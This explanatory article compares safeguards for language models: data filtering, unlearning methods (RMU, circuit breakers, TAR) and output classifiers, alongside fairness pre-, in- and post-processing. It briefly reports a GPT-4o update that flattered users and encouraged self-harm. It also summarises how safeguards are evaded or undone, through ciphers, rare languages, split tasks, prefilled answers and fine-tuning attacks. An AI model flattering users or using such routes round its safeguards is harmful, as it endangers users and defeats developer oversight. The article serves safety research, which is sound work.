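# Training data filtering, training objectives and output classifiers compared as safeguards for AI models

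## Three places to intervene and three ways to judge the result

A large language model is a neural network that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next token (a word or a piece of a word). It learns to do this from trillions of tokens of text, and in the process it also learns facts and skills that people can use to do harm, such as laboratory methods for altering viruses and techniques for breaking into computers. Safeguards are the measures a developer takes to keep a model from helping people do such harm. In 2025 several developers added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological or chemical weapons, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review by more than 100 independent experts.

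A developer can put a safeguard in three main places. Data filtering removes or masks chosen material before or during training. A developer can also alter the training objective, the quantity that training optimises, to suppress or confine an ability. An output classifier is a separate model or probe that checks a running model's exchanges and can block them; despite the name, it often checks the user's input too. Fairness researchers call these places pre-processing, in-processing and post-processing. *An Operational Perspective to Fairness Interventions* (Hsu, Chen and colleagues, 2023) defines them as adjustments to the data, the model and the model's outputs.

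### From web text to a user's screen

K2-Horizon, a family of six language models from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence in Abu Dhabi, is a convenient example because its developers released the training data and code along with the models. The largest has 375 billion parameters, or weights, which are the numbers that make up the model and that training adjusts. In *K2-Horizon*, the K2 Team (2026) describes how it was developed.

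The team first gathered web crawls, Wikipedia, scientific papers, patents and other text, then removed duplicates, unwanted web addresses and personal information. Classifiers scored 7.75 billion web documents for quality, and the team used the scores to build its training subsets. This is data filtering, but it selects for quality rather than hazard, so a well-written virology paper would presumably score high. A hazard filter runs at the same point in the pipeline but classifies text by hazard. It also has to cover more than the web crawl, since about 10 trillion tokens of the model family's pretraining text are synthetic, or machine-written.

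Pretraining comes next, and gives the model most of its knowledge. The 375-billion-parameter model went through 15.1 trillion tokens. At each position *t* in a text, the model assigns a probability to every token that might follow, and training adjusts the weights to reduce the loss

L = −Σₜ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁),

which is small when the model gave high probability to the tokens that did follow. This is the training objective in its ordinary form. It treats all tokens alike, so the model gets better at predicting whatever the text contains, hazardous or not. A developer who wants to alter the objective adds a term to this loss, or changes which weights a given passage may update.

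Midtraining continues training with the same objective on more carefully selected text. The large K2-Horizon model used another 1.9 trillion tokens in this phase, with more long documents, code, reasoning and records of software agents at work. The term has no standard definition. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) uses it for any phase between pretraining and post-training, and some researchers call the same phase annealing. The amount of text also varies a good deal. *Olmo 3* (2025) reports using 100 billion tokens to midtrain another open model, after as many as 5.9 trillion tokens of pretraining. A data filter has to cover midtraining as well, since developers often include a lot of specialised technical text in it.

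Post-training then shapes how the model behaves. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, a checking program scores the results, and training makes the successful behaviour more likely. The K2 Team trained five separate experts this way, for search, knowledge work, tool use, scientific reasoning and instruction following, and merged their weights into one model. The team then used supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learned from worked demonstrations. Fine-tuning means any further training of an existing model on a smaller body of text. Refusal training, which teaches a model to decline certain requests, also usually happens during post-training, and it leaves the underlying knowledge in place.

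Once a model is deployed, its weights no longer change, and the safeguards operate in the system around it. An output classifier can screen the user's request before the model receives it, screen the reply before the user sees it, or read the model's internal activations while it computes.

These places overlap. In loss masking, a developer leaves a hazardous token in the text but drops its term from the sum above, which is both a choice of data and a change to training. It counts as data filtering here because the developer's decision is about material. Unlearning, which is further training meant to remove knowledge from a finished model, is also hard to classify because it happens after pretraining and depends on chosen data. The developer chooses a forget set, with material related to the abilities to be removed, and a retain set, with material related to the abilities to be kept. Unlearning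 counts as an altered training objective because the objective removes the knowledge, typically with one term that disrupts the model on the forget set and another that preserves its performance on the retain set.

### Open and closed weights

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also makes a broader distinction, between safeguards that developers build into a model's parameters and safeguards outside them. This distinction may be the more important one for anyone deciding whether to publish a model.

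*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) defines an open-weight model as one whose parameters anyone can download. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights on its own servers and gives users access through an app or a programming interface. Anyone who has the weights can run the model without an external classifier. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) calls such filters trivial to disable. Anyone with the weights can also fine-tune the model until a safeguard inside them stops working, and the developer cannot recall the model. Casper and colleagues compare two OpenAI releases. When outside testers found that an April 2025 update of GPT-4o flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, the company reverted to the earlier version. It could not do this with gpt-oss-120b,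 an open-weight model with more than three million downloads a month.

Open weights also have benefits, including independent safety research and the ability to keep sensitive data on one's own machines. Model size offers some protection against misuse. The weights of the largest K2-Horizon model fill 758 gigabytes, and Tse and colleagues argue that the compute and expertise needed to serve and fine-tune such models concentrate the risk among well-resourced actors. This protection is limited because, as they also point out, one person who strips the safeguards can share the altered copy with everyone else. Some closed models can be tampered with too, since some companies sell fine-tuning as a service, and researchers have used such services to bring out harmful behaviour.

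### Knowledge, skill and propensity

Safeguards differ in whether they try to remove knowledge, skill or propensity. Knowledge means facts, such as which viral vectors can carry genes into both dividing and non-dividing cells. Skill is the ability to carry out a task, such as finding an unreported flaw in a program and writing code that exploits it. Propensity is a tendency to produce harmful text, such as answering a stranger with racist abuse.

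O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) suspect in *Deep Ignorance* that filtering works far better for knowledge than for propensities. Precise scientific facts come from a small share of the training documents, so a model trained without those documents may never learn the facts. Toxicity and willingness to comply with harmful requests require no precise knowledge, and a model can pick them up almost anywhere. This hypothesis fits a pattern Casper and colleagues see across published work, in which filtering out whole scientific or engineering domains has held up better than filtering for toxicity. It is less clear how well filtering works for skills. Offensive hacking and defensive security, for example, draw on much of the same material, and their review leaves open whether a filter can separate them.

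Most of the evidence on hazardous knowledge comes from one test, WMDP (Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy). Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, had academics and technical consultants write four-option multiple-choice questions on biology, cybersecurity and chemistry, at a cost of more than $200,000. To avoid publishing dangerous knowledge, the writers asked about its precursors, neighbours and components. The version in common use has 3,668 questions, which *ICCU* (2026), a study of unlearning, breaks down as 1,273 on biology, 1,987 on cybersecurity and 408 on chemistry.

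A low WMDP score suggests that a model lacks the knowledge to help with a weapon. A high score is weaker evidence that it could help because, as Li and colleagues acknowledge, the model may still be unable to combine the facts into a working sequence of steps. Even a low score can overstate what a model knows. Random guessing gives 25%, but O'Brien and colleagues found that always picking the longest answer gives 46% on the biology questions, so a model could score in the forties there while knowing no virology. They built a stricter set of 868 biology questions by removing those that three other models could answer from the options alone.

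### Tamper-resistance, evasion and side effects

Tamper-resistance is how much fine-tuning or other change to the weights a safeguard can withstand. To measure it for hazardous knowledge, researchers fine-tune the protected model on hazardous text and test it at intervals to see when the ability returns. They report the result in steps, each of which is one update of the weights from one batch of text. In O'Brien and colleagues' attacks, a batch held 16 passages of 2,048 tokens, or about 33,000 tokens. They also fine-tuned on harmless encyclopedia text, because ordinary customisation can unintentionally undo a safeguard.

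Step counts from different papers are hard to compare, because an attacker who picks a poor learning rate will make almost any defence look strong. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal et al., 2026) notes that inventors of defences often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of steps, while outside teams break the best of these defences in several hundred. The benchmark tries 40 settings for each attack on each model. It counts an attack only if the model's general ability falls by no more than 10%, because a model badly damaged by fine-tuning may comply with every request but be useless. At least one attack succeeded against each of the 21 models tested. The tests concerned refusal, so they do not show how models that never learned the material would fare.

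Evasion means getting the unwanted output without changing the model's weights. Users have done it by writing requests in cipher or in a language that is rare in the training data, and by splitting a task into innocent-looking parts. If the model lacks a fact, a user can paste in a document that contains it. Researchers measure evasion by the share of attacks that succeed, or by how far a score such as WMDP rises under attack. The results depend heavily on the attacker. The K2 Team ran a fixed set of known attacks once each, and the largest K2-Horizon model averaged 0.918 out of 1 for resisting them. The team warns that this score is probably optimistic, because nobody adapted the attacks to the model's replies.

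Side effects are losses of useful ability, wrongly refused requests and added computation. The usual check for lost ability is MMLU, a multiple-choice test of 57 school, university and professional subjects. An average over so many subjects can hide damage close to the target, so O'Brien and colleagues scored ordinary school and college biology separately from the non-biological subjects. Testers check for wrong refusals with harmless prompts that look dangerous. The largest K2-Horizon model refused about half of the hardest of these. Its average score for handling harmless requests was still higher than that of its predecessor, K2-V2 (0.800 compared with 0.637), but its score for resisting attacks was lower (the 0.918 above, compared with 0.967). A data filter adds computation once, before training, while an output classifier adds it on every exchange.

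### Precision, recall and the threshold

Data filters and output classifiers both involve a tradeoff between catching harmful material and sparing harmless material, which precision and recall measure. Precision is the share of flagged items that are harmful, and recall is the share of harmful items that the filter or classifier flags.

The simplest filter in *Deep Ignorance* is a list of 6,178 biological terms, which flags any document containing two or more of them. On a labelled test set it reached 98% recall and 44% precision. Worked back into approximate counts, those rates look like this:

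| | Related to biological threats | Harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 10,600 | 13,500 |
| Passed | 200 | 6,000 |

The list missed almost nothing, and more than half of what it caught was innocent. (The test set was full of ordinary biology papers, which share much of their vocabulary with the dangerous ones.)

A word list offers little room for adjustment, but a classifier gives each document a score, usually between 0 and 1, and the developer chooses the threshold above which to remove documents. Lowering the threshold raises recall and usually lowers precision. O'Brien and colleagues passed the documents that the list had flagged to such a classifier. The two stages together removed 2.02% of the midtraining documents with the threshold at 0.5 and 4.96% with it at 0.0105. The researchers preferred the lower threshold for their main experiments because they would rather lose harmless text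 than let hazardous text through.

Accepting false alarms in order to catch more harmful material is harder to justify at deployment, where each false alarm denies someone an answer and harmful requests may be very rare. Suppose one request in 10,000 is harmful, and a classifier catches 99% of harmful requests while wrongly flagging 1% of the rest. Out of a million requests, it blocks 99 of the 100 harmful ones and about 10,000 legitimate ones, so its precision is about 1%. The false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.01% for even half of the blocked requests to be harmful, and raising the threshold to get there would let more harmful requests through.

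## Fairness research: correcting the data, the training or the decisions

A threshold that works well for a whole population can produce many more errors for one group than for another. Fairness researchers have mostly studied this problem in models that make a yes-or-no prediction about a person, such as whether a borrower will repay a loan or whether a defendant will be arrested again. The models learn from tables in which each row is a person and each column is a fact such as age, income or education. Deleting the column for race or sex does little good, because a model can often infer a person's race or sex from the other columns.

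Most of the comparisons use one of two definitions of fairness. Demographic parity requires the same acceptance rate in every group. Equalised odds, which Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) proposed in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, requires the same error rates. Write G for a person's group, Y for the true outcome (1 if the person would repay) and Ŷ for the decision (1 if the lender accepts). Equalised odds then means that, for any two groups a and b,

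P(Ŷ = 1 | G = a, Y = y) = P(Ŷ = 1 | G = b, Y = y), for y = 0 and y = 1.

When y = 1, this probability is the true-positive rate, the share of people who get a loan among those who would repay it. When y = 0, it is the false-positive rate, the same share among those who would default. Hardt and colleagues objected to demographic parity partly because it rules out even a perfect predictor whenever the groups repay at different rates, whereas a perfect predictor always satisfies equalised odds.

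### Reweighing the data

Faisal Kamiran and Toon Calders published one of the best-known pre-processing methods, reweighing, in 2012. It leaves every record as it is but makes some count for more than others in training. A record from group g with outcome y gets the weight

w(g, y) = P(G = g) P(Y = y) / P(G = g, Y = y).

The numerator is how common that combination would be if group and outcome were unrelated, and the denominator is how common it actually is. Suppose a bank has records of 100 past borrowers, 50 from each of two groups, and 35 of group A repaid but only 25 of group B:

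| | Records | Weight | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A, repaid | 35 | 0.86 | 30 |
| Group A, defaulted | 15 | 1.33 | 20 |
| Group B, repaid | 25 | 1.20 | 30 |
| Group B, defaulted | 25 | 0.80 | 20 |

In the weighted data, 60% of each group repaid, so group membership no longer predicts repayment. The bank can then train almost any kind of model on this data. Reweighing also keeps all the records, unlike toxicity filters that remove text in minority dialects along with abuse. But it doesn't guarantee that the finished model will treat the groups equally, because the weights only equalize overall repayment rates, and the model may still use combinations of other columns that bring the disparity back.

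### Training under a constraint

An in-processing method puts the fairness requirement into the training itself. Instead of simply minimising errors, the developer looks for the classifier h that solves

minimise P(h(X) ≠ Y), subject to |P(h(X) = 1 | G = a, Y = y) − P(h(X) = 1 | G = b, Y = y)| ≤ ε for y = 0 and y = 1,

where X stands for the columns the model may use and ε is the largest gap in error rates that the developer will tolerate. This is hard to solve directly. Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Non-Discriminatory Predictors*, proved that learning such a classifier is computationally intractable in general.

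In 2018 Alekh Agarwal and colleagues found a practical way to approach it with ordinary training algorithms. Their method gives each constraint a price, λ, and adds the priced violations to the error:

L(h, λ) = error(h) + Σₖ λₖ (gapₖ(h) − ε).

The procedure trains a classifier with the current penalties, raises the penalty for any constraint that the classifier violates, and trains again. While the penalties are fixed, the added term makes some mistakes count more than others. Wrongly refusing a creditworthy member of group B might count twice as much as wrongly refusing a creditworthy member of group A. Any learning algorithm that can weight mistakes unequally can therefore do the training. One version of the method ends with a random mixture of the classifiers it has produced, and another tries a grid of penalties and keeps the best single classifier. The drawback, as *A Near-Optimal Algorithm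 for Debiasing Trained Machine Learning Models* (2021) points out, is that the developer may have to retrain the model many times before the procedure settles.

### Adjusting the decisions

Hardt and colleagues' post-processing method changes how a lender uses a trained model's score without changing the model. To work out an acceptance rule for each group, the lender needs a sample of past cases with the score, group and true outcome for each. To apply the rule, the lender needs only the applicant's score and group.

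For each group, every threshold on the score gives a false-positive rate and a true-positive rate, and plotting these pairs produces a curve. A lender can also reach points below the curve by randomising, for example by tossing a coin to choose between two thresholds. Equalised odds requires a single point that the lender can reach for every group, so the group whose outcomes the model predicts worst limits how accurate decisions can be for all groups.

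Suppose that at a false-positive rate of 20%, the true-positive rate is 80% in group A and 70% in group B. The lender has no way to raise B to 80% without also accepting more of B's defaulters. But it can bring A down. For each applicant from A, it uses A's normal rule with probability 5/6, and otherwise ignores the score and accepts with probability 20%. The rates for A become

false positives: 5/6 × 20% + 1/6 × 20% = 20%,

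true positives: 5/6 × 80% + 1/6 × 20% = 70%.

Both groups now have the same error rates, but only because decisions about group A have become less accurate. Of every 1,000 people in A who would repay, 100 more are refused a loan, yet the lender avoids no bad loans. One applicant in six from A gets a decision unrelated to their finances. Nobody in B is better off. The lender also loses money. Hardt and colleagues consider this a merit of the method, because the lender can recover the loss by finding information that better predicts repayment in B.

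They also proposed a weaker standard, equal opportunity, which equalises only the true-positive rates. The lender could meet it by leaving A's rule as it was and lowering B's threshold until 80% of B's repayers qualified, but it would then make more bad loans in B.

Hardt and colleagues estimated these costs with 301,536 American credit scores from 2003, covering four racial groups. They assumed that a loan was worth making for the lender if the chance of default was below 18%. A single threshold for everyone earned 99.3% of the profit from the most profitable set of thresholds, while equal opportunity earned 92.8%, equalised odds 80.2% and demographic parity 69.8%. The scores predicted default most accurately for white borrowers. Under equalised odds, the lender could not use that extra accuracy, and creditworthy people in all four groups found it slightly harder to get a loan.

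### Comparisons on equal terms

Early comparisons of fairness methods found none that was consistently best. *A comparative study of fairness-enhancing interventions in machine learning* (Friedler, Scheidegger and colleagues, 2018) tested one method that edits the data and three that change the training. It used five datasets on income, credit, reoffending and firefighters' promotions, and randomly split each one ten times into two-thirds for training and one-third for testing. No method was both fairer and more accurate than the others on all the datasets, and each method's results varied a great deal from one split to the next.

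Some of that variation must come from small samples. The firefighter dataset has 118 people, which leaves about 39 for the test. But results also varied on a census dataset with about 30,000 usable records. On that dataset, one of the training methods seemed to offer the best balance of accuracy and fairness between the sexes, but its fairness varied so much that Friedler and colleagues doubted it was the best choice. Some versions of the data-editing method were also consistently more accurate when the data recorded race as "White" or "not White" than when they listed several groups.

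Their four methods did not include post-processing. *Metrics and methods for a systematic comparison of fairness-aware machine learning algorithms* (Jones, Hickey and colleagues, 2020) compared 28 combinations of learning algorithm and fairness method, and also excluded post-processing. It found that fairness methods could work without much loss of predictive power, and that the results depended on the dataset.

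Meanwhile hundreds of papers had reported improvements on post-processing. Cruz and Hardt (2023), in *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, argued that two errors confounded many of these comparisons. (Hardt is also a co-author of the 2016 method, so he had a stake in the result.)

One error was to compare methods that were allowed different amounts of unfairness. Researchers usually applied post-processing to make the error rates exactly equal, while the methods that change the data or the training left a small gap. In the example above, allowing a gap of five percentage points halves the loss, because the lender can use A's normal rule eleven times in twelve and keep A's true-positive rate at 75%. Cruz and Hardt wrote a version of post-processing that finds the best thresholds for any permitted gap, so they could compare methods at the same level of fairness.

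The other error was comparing methods that started from different underlying models. A method that starts from a better predictor may do better regardless of how it handles fairness. To correct for this, Cruz and Hardt took each fairness-trained model and chose new thresholds for each group purely for accuracy, a step they call unprocessing. This gave them the unconstrained model implicit in the fair one, which they could compare with models trained without any fairness method.

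The study covered 11,000 models trained and evaluated across six datasets. The main tests used five prediction tasks from the US Census Bureau's American Community Survey, including income and health insurance coverage, with between 0.6 and 2.3 million records each. For each task, the researchers paired four learning algorithms with compatible methods from a set of two pre-processing and three in-processing methods, and trained 50 versions of each combination with different settings. They then picked the single model with the highest accuracy after unprocessing, without regard to fairness, and adjusted its thresholds for each permitted gap.

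That model, with different thresholds, matched or beat all 1,000 models on every task and at every level of fairness, within statistical error. Without post-processing, the two pre-processing methods gave poor trade-offs between fairness and accuracy. Agarwal and colleagues' method did much better, but took about ten times as long to train as the ordinary model.

This is strong evidence that adjusting the thresholds works at least as well as the alternatives, given a good enough score. It is weaker evidence against working on the data or the training at all. On three of the five tasks, the most accurate model after unprocessing had been trained with a fairness method. Two of these models used a pre-processing method that removes correlations with race, and the third used the grid version of Agarwal and colleagues' method. Cruz and Hardt suggest that these methods happened to produce more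 accurate scores, possibly because they used more computation. They did not include reweighing, and they tested only tabular data.

### Using several corrections at once

A developer can intervene at more than one stage. In *Cascaded Debiasing*, Ghai, Mishra and Mueller (2022) tested nine methods individually and in 50 combinations on four datasets, using the same simple type of model throughout. With no correction, the gap between groups was below one percentage point in 2% of their measurements. With three corrections, one at each stage, the share rose to 12%.

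Three corrections were no more likely than two to give the better fairness result, and they gave worse predictive performance 75% of the time. Which methods were combined mattered more than how many. One combination of three methods appeared among the ten best more often than any other, and replacing only its last method produced the combination that appeared most often among the ten worst.

Ghai and colleagues also looked at what happened to each group, which the gap alone doesn't show. On census income data, 13 of the interventions narrowed the gap between men and women in the share of high earners wrongly classed as low earners. In 10 of those cases, the error rate rose for men, women or both, as it did for group A in the lending example. Across all the datasets, the F1 score (a single number that combines precision and recall) fell from 69% with no corrections to 61% with three for the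 privileged groups, and from 63% to 49% for the groups the corrections were supposed to help.

A second correction can also go too far. Nagireddy, Ju and colleagues (2023), in *Function Composition in Trustworthy Machine Learning*, tested nine sequences of corrections on seven datasets. They measured fairness mainly by dividing the disadvantaged group's rate of favourable decisions by the other group's, so 1 means parity. American employment guidelines treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of discrimination. When a model started below 0.6 and was still below 0.8 after its training data was changed, it helped to add a post-processing method that reverses uncertain decisions in the disadvantaged group's favour. But when changing the data had already brought a very unfair model close to parity, a further correction often made it substantially unfair to the other group.

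Nagireddy and colleagues found post-processing on its own rather inconsistent, and often worse than changing the training. They asked a different question from Cruz and Hardt, so the two findings don't necessarily conflict. Nagireddy and colleagues tested each method as their software supplied it and measured the resulting fairness ratio. They did not compare the methods at equal levels of fairness or adjust for differences in the underlying score, and neither did Ghai and colleagues. Their results are more informative about what a practitioner might get from standard software than about what post-processing can achieve at its best.

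### When adjustment makes the gap wider

In *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (September 2026), Narla applied one widely used post-processing program to 21 model-dataset pairs in areas including criminal justice, lending, health care and education. The program set thresholds for demographic parity, and Narla recorded the difference in the rate of positive predictions between the most and least favoured groups.

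The program reduced this difference in 9 of the 14 pairings where it started above 0.2, but increased it in 3 of the 4 where it started below 0.05. Narla concludes that developers should measure the disparity before and after they try to correct it.

The five failures among the very unequal models were problems of measurement. Four came from datasets with tiny groups. The test data on criminal defendants, for example, included seven Asian defendants and one Native American, and so few people could determine the size of the whole gap. When Narla left out groups with fewer than 30 test records, the program reduced the gap in all four cases. In the fifth, the program had chosen thresholds using the same records the model had learned from, on which the model was almost perfect, and the gap had risen from 0.235 to 0.363. With thresholds chosen on separate records, it fell to 0.007. Cruz and Hardt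 had avoided both problems in their census tests by using only the four largest racial groups and choosing thresholds on separate data.

The evidence of harm to models that were already nearly fair is thin. It rests on four pairings from two lending datasets, and in one of the three cases of harm the gap grew only from 0.018 to 0.019. The clearest case is a model of agricultural loans, where the gap between types of business rose from 0.009 to 0.031. But that model had originally predicted default for only about 2% of borrowers, which left little room for a gap. After the adjustment it predicted default for between 16% and 19%, although only 5% of borrowers defaulted.

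Post-processing had a similar effect on a consumer loan model that had flagged the poorest quarter of borrowers as likely defaulters 2.8 times as often as the richest quarter. It brought the ratio almost exactly to 1, but by raising the flagged share from under 4% to about 40% in every income group, when the true default rate was 20%. The result would look like a success to someone who checked only the ratio. Part of the increase in flagging came from the program's settings, which made it maximise a different measure of accuracy from the one used to set the original threshold. Narla did not run the test that would separate the effect of the settings from that of the fairness constraint.

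### What the final step can recover

Hardt and colleagues had a theoretical reason to expect that adjusting decisions could be enough. The best possible score, R*, is the true probability that a person will repay given their group and everything in the other columns. A lender who knows only R* and the group can imitate any fair classifier that uses all the columns. For each applicant, the lender picks at random another person with the same group and the same R*, and gives the applicant the decision the classifier would give that other person. Both people have the same chance of repaying, so the swap doesn't change any group's error rates. Once the lender has R*, therefore, the remaining columns cannot improve the decisions.

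Real scores fall short of R*, but Hardt and colleagues showed that the loss is limited. If Ŷ is the best equalised-odds rule that a lender can get from an actual score R, and Y* is the best equalised-odds rule of any kind, then

E[loss(Ŷ)] ≤ E[loss(Y*)] + 2√2 · d(R, R*).

Here d is the largest difference between the shares of people that the two scores put above a given threshold, among people in the same group with the same true outcome. A score close to the best possible one gives decisions close to the best possible fair decisions.

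Woodworth and colleagues showed how bad the results can be when the score is not close. In their example, there are two groups, and half of the people repay. Group membership matches the outcome for 90% of people, and one other column, say a record of past payments, matches it for 80%. Among people with the same outcome, group membership and the payment record are unrelated. Deciding by group alone gives an error rate of 10%, and adding the payment record cannot lower it. A model trained to make as few wrong decisions as possible will therefore go by group alone, which makes its decisions as discriminatory as they could be.

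If the lender tries to correct the decisions after training, it has only each applicant's group and a decision that always matches the group. Equalised odds forbids using either, so the lender has to treat everyone the same, and half of its decisions are wrong. If it had instead trained the model with the fairness requirement, the model would have used the payment record and been wrong only 20% of the time. If the group and the payment record were both more reliable predictors, the model trained to be fair could be almost perfect, but the corrected decisions would still be wrong half the time.

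This is compatible with the guarantee that Hardt and colleagues proved, because the model here gives only a yes or a no. Suppose it gave probabilities instead. For the group that usually repays, the chance of repayment would be 97% with a good payment record and 69% with a bad one. For the other group, it would be 31% and 3%. Post-processing would recover the fair rule from these probabilities, because they still distinguish good payment records from bad ones within each group. Thresholds of 80% for the first group and 20% for the second would accept exactly the people with good payment records.

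Woodworth and colleagues showed, however, that having the model give a numerical score does not always solve the problem. If the model can use only a few columns, it will again use the group column and ignore the payment record. They concluded that a developer generally has to consider fairness during training, and recommended training under an approximate fairness constraint and then correcting the decisions with fresh data.

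Cruz and Hardt saw no sign of these failures in their datasets. They suggest that modern learning algorithms produce scores close to the best possible on tabular data of this kind. If so, their experiments are consistent with the proof, since correcting at the end works if the earlier steps have kept the necessary information but can fail completely if they have discarded it.

### Four conditions behind the success of post-processing

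Post-processing worked well in these experiments because four conditions held. Those conditions may or may not hold when the aim is to stop a language model from giving hazardous help.

The test cases were old records from surveys, courts and lenders. Nobody in them was trying to defeat the rule, and nobody could change an answer after a refusal and apply again. Someone who wants hazardous help can reword a request as often as the system allows, and these tests don't measure how well an output classifier works against people who do that.

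The operator also controlled how scores became decisions. A lender calculates the score, applies the threshold and sends out the decision, so the applicant cannot use the model without the threshold. Over which AI models do developers have this kind of control, and how long can they keep it?

Fairness researchers could measure the property they cared about on labelled cases. In the credit data, the label recorded whether each borrower had fallen at least 90 days behind on a debt within about two years. Hardt and colleagues warned, however, that the recorded outcome may be unreliable or biased. Applying this approach to AI safeguards raises the questions of what would count as a labelled case of a model giving someone real help with a weapon, and how good a substitute a multiple-choice test such as WMDP is.

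Finally, a lender wants the score to estimate repayment as accurately as possible, and the correction only changes how the lender acts on it. An AI developer has to decide whether to let a model learn how to make a virus more dangerous and then check what it tells people, or to keep the model from learning this at all.

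## Unlearning: training a finished model to lose hazardous knowledge

Unlearning takes a short round of extra training on a finished model, which requires far less compute than filtering the data and pretraining again. In early tests, scores on hazardous questions fell close to the level of guessing, with little apparent loss of other abilities. When researchers then fine-tuned the unlearned models, most of the hazardous knowledge came back.

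### RMU: scrambling the activations

Li and colleagues published a method called RMU (Representation Misdirection for Unlearning) together with the WMDP test. A language model processes text in a series of layers, each of which turns every token into a long list of numbers, called activations, that the next layer takes as input. RMU makes the activations at one layer useless when the text is about a hazardous subject.

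The developer keeps a frozen copy of the original model and draws a random vector u of length 1, which stays the same throughout. On the forget set, training minimises

L_forget = average over tokens t of ‖M(t) − c·u‖²,

where M(t) stands for the activations of token t in the updated model and c is a constant that sets how large they should become. On the retain set, it minimises

L_retain = average over tokens t of ‖M(t) − M₀(t)‖²,

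where M₀ is the frozen copy. The full objective is L_forget + α · L_retain, and α sets how much weight ordinary text gets. The first term pushes all hazardous tokens towards the same meaningless vector, which the later layers have trouble processing. The second keeps the activations on ordinary text where they were. Only the chosen layer and the two before it change, and a few hundred updates are enough.

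In an earlier version, called CUT, Li and colleagues steered the model's activations in a direction meant to make them resemble a novice's. They found that the direction didn't matter. The method worked because it made the activations large, so they switched to a random direction.

Their forget set consisted of the biology papers behind the WMDP questions and hacking-related documents from the code-sharing site GitHub, and their retain set was Wikipedia text. They did not try to remove chemistry, because they were unsure that the benefit would justify the damage to general ability. These were the scores before and after unlearning, in per cent:

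| Model | WMDP biology | WMDP cybersecurity | MMLU, all subjects | MMLU, virology |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 63.7 → 31.2 | 44.0 → 28.2 | 58.1 → 57.1 | 52.4 → 25.9 |
| Yi-34B | 75.3 → 30.7 | 49.7 → 29.0 | 72.6 → 70.6 | 57.2 → 22.3 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 74.8 → 34.0 | 52.0 → 30.8 | 68.2 → 67.1 | 50.0 → 34.3 |

The MMLU average fell by two points at most, but scores fell much further in subjects close to the target. Two of the three models scored at about chance on introductory virology afterwards, and Yi-34B's score on computer security fell from 84% to 46%. College biology scores fell much less (from 88.9% to 84.0% for Yi-34B). Li and colleagues also found a large loss in a neighbouring subject when they used RMU to remove knowledge of law from Zephyr-7B, whose jurisprudence score fell from 71.3% to 37.0%. They suggested that a company could serve the unlearned model to the public and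 the original to vetted virologists and security professionals.

The evidence that unlearning removed the knowledge was mixed from the start. Li and colleagues ran an automated search for jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safeguards. It got a hazardous answer from the original Yi-34B in fewer than 50 steps but only gibberish from the unlearned version after 2,500. The test used only one question from each subject. They also trained simple classifiers to read the right answers from the unlearned models' activations, and these did only slightly better than guessing. But they conceded that a method that changes three layers "perhaps obfuscates knowledge more than unlearns it". When they fine-tuned an unlearned Mistral-7B on the cybersecurity forget set, its WMDP score recovered. They considered preventing this outside the method's purpose, since a company that keeps its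 weights private can apply unlearning as the last step before serving the model.

### Circuit breaking: turning harmful activations aside

RMU needs a suitable value of c for each model, and Li and colleagues used 6.5 for Zephyr-7B but 300 for the other two. In *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024) found an objective without this constant. They also had the broader aim of stopping a model from completing harmful answers of any kind, whatever the prompt.

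Their method requires the activations on harmful text to be at right angles to the original ones. The usual measure of the angle between two vectors is cosine similarity, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The two terms are

L_harmful = max(0, cos(M(x), M₀(x))) and L_retain = ‖M(x) − M₀(x)‖,

with harmful text in the first and ordinary text in the second. The maximum stops the first term from pushing any further once the vectors are at right angles. Training starts with all the weight on the first term and shifts it gradually until the two count equally.

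Harmful training text has to be chosen with some care when the model already refuses harmful requests. Zou and colleagues trained on harmful answers with the requests removed, so that the training acted on the state the model would be in after an attacker had got past its refusals. The retain set included ordinary conversations, harmless requests that look dangerous, and examples of proper refusals.

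They tested the result mainly against evasion. Averaged over ten conditions, nine of which were attacks, Llama-3-8B-Instruct complied with 38.1% of harmful requests before circuit breaking and 3.8% after it. In one attack, where the attacker writes the opening words of the model's answer, the rate fell from 84.9% to 3.3%. The model's score on MT-Bench, a conversation test marked out of 10, barely changed (8.05 to 8.00).

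Circuit breaking, which O'Brien and colleagues later combined with data filtering, gave no such protection against tampering. In *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024) put the circuit-broken Llama model through five fine-tuning attacks. Jailbreaks then succeeded 84.8% of the time on average, compared with 72.5% for the ordinary model after the same attacks.

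### TAR: training against a simulated attacker

Tamirisa and colleagues proposed a method that includes the attack in the training. TAR (Tampering Attack Resistance) starts from a model that has already gone through ordinary unlearning. At each round, the procedure makes a copy and fine-tunes it on hazardous text for 64 steps, as an attacker would. It measures how much the copy has recovered, then changes the original weights in the direction that would have left the copy worse off. In symbols, it looks for weights θ that

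minimise λ₁ · E[L_TR(attack(θ))] + λ₂ · L_retain(θ),

where the average E is over a set of simulated attacks, L_TR is small when the attack has failed, and L_retain keeps both the predictions and the activations on ordinary text close to what they were. An exact solution would have to trace how every weight affects all 64 steps of the attack. To avoid this expense, the procedure treats the attack as a fixed shift in the weights and applies the correction calculated for the copy directly to the original.

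Tamirisa and colleagues had more success when L_TR maximised entropy after the attack than when it maximised the attacker's own training loss, the more obvious choice. Entropy measures how evenly the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens, and maximising it kept the attacked copy's predictions vague throughout the simulated fine-tuning. Maximising the attacker's loss made that loss enormous for the first few steps of the attack, but it then quickly fell.

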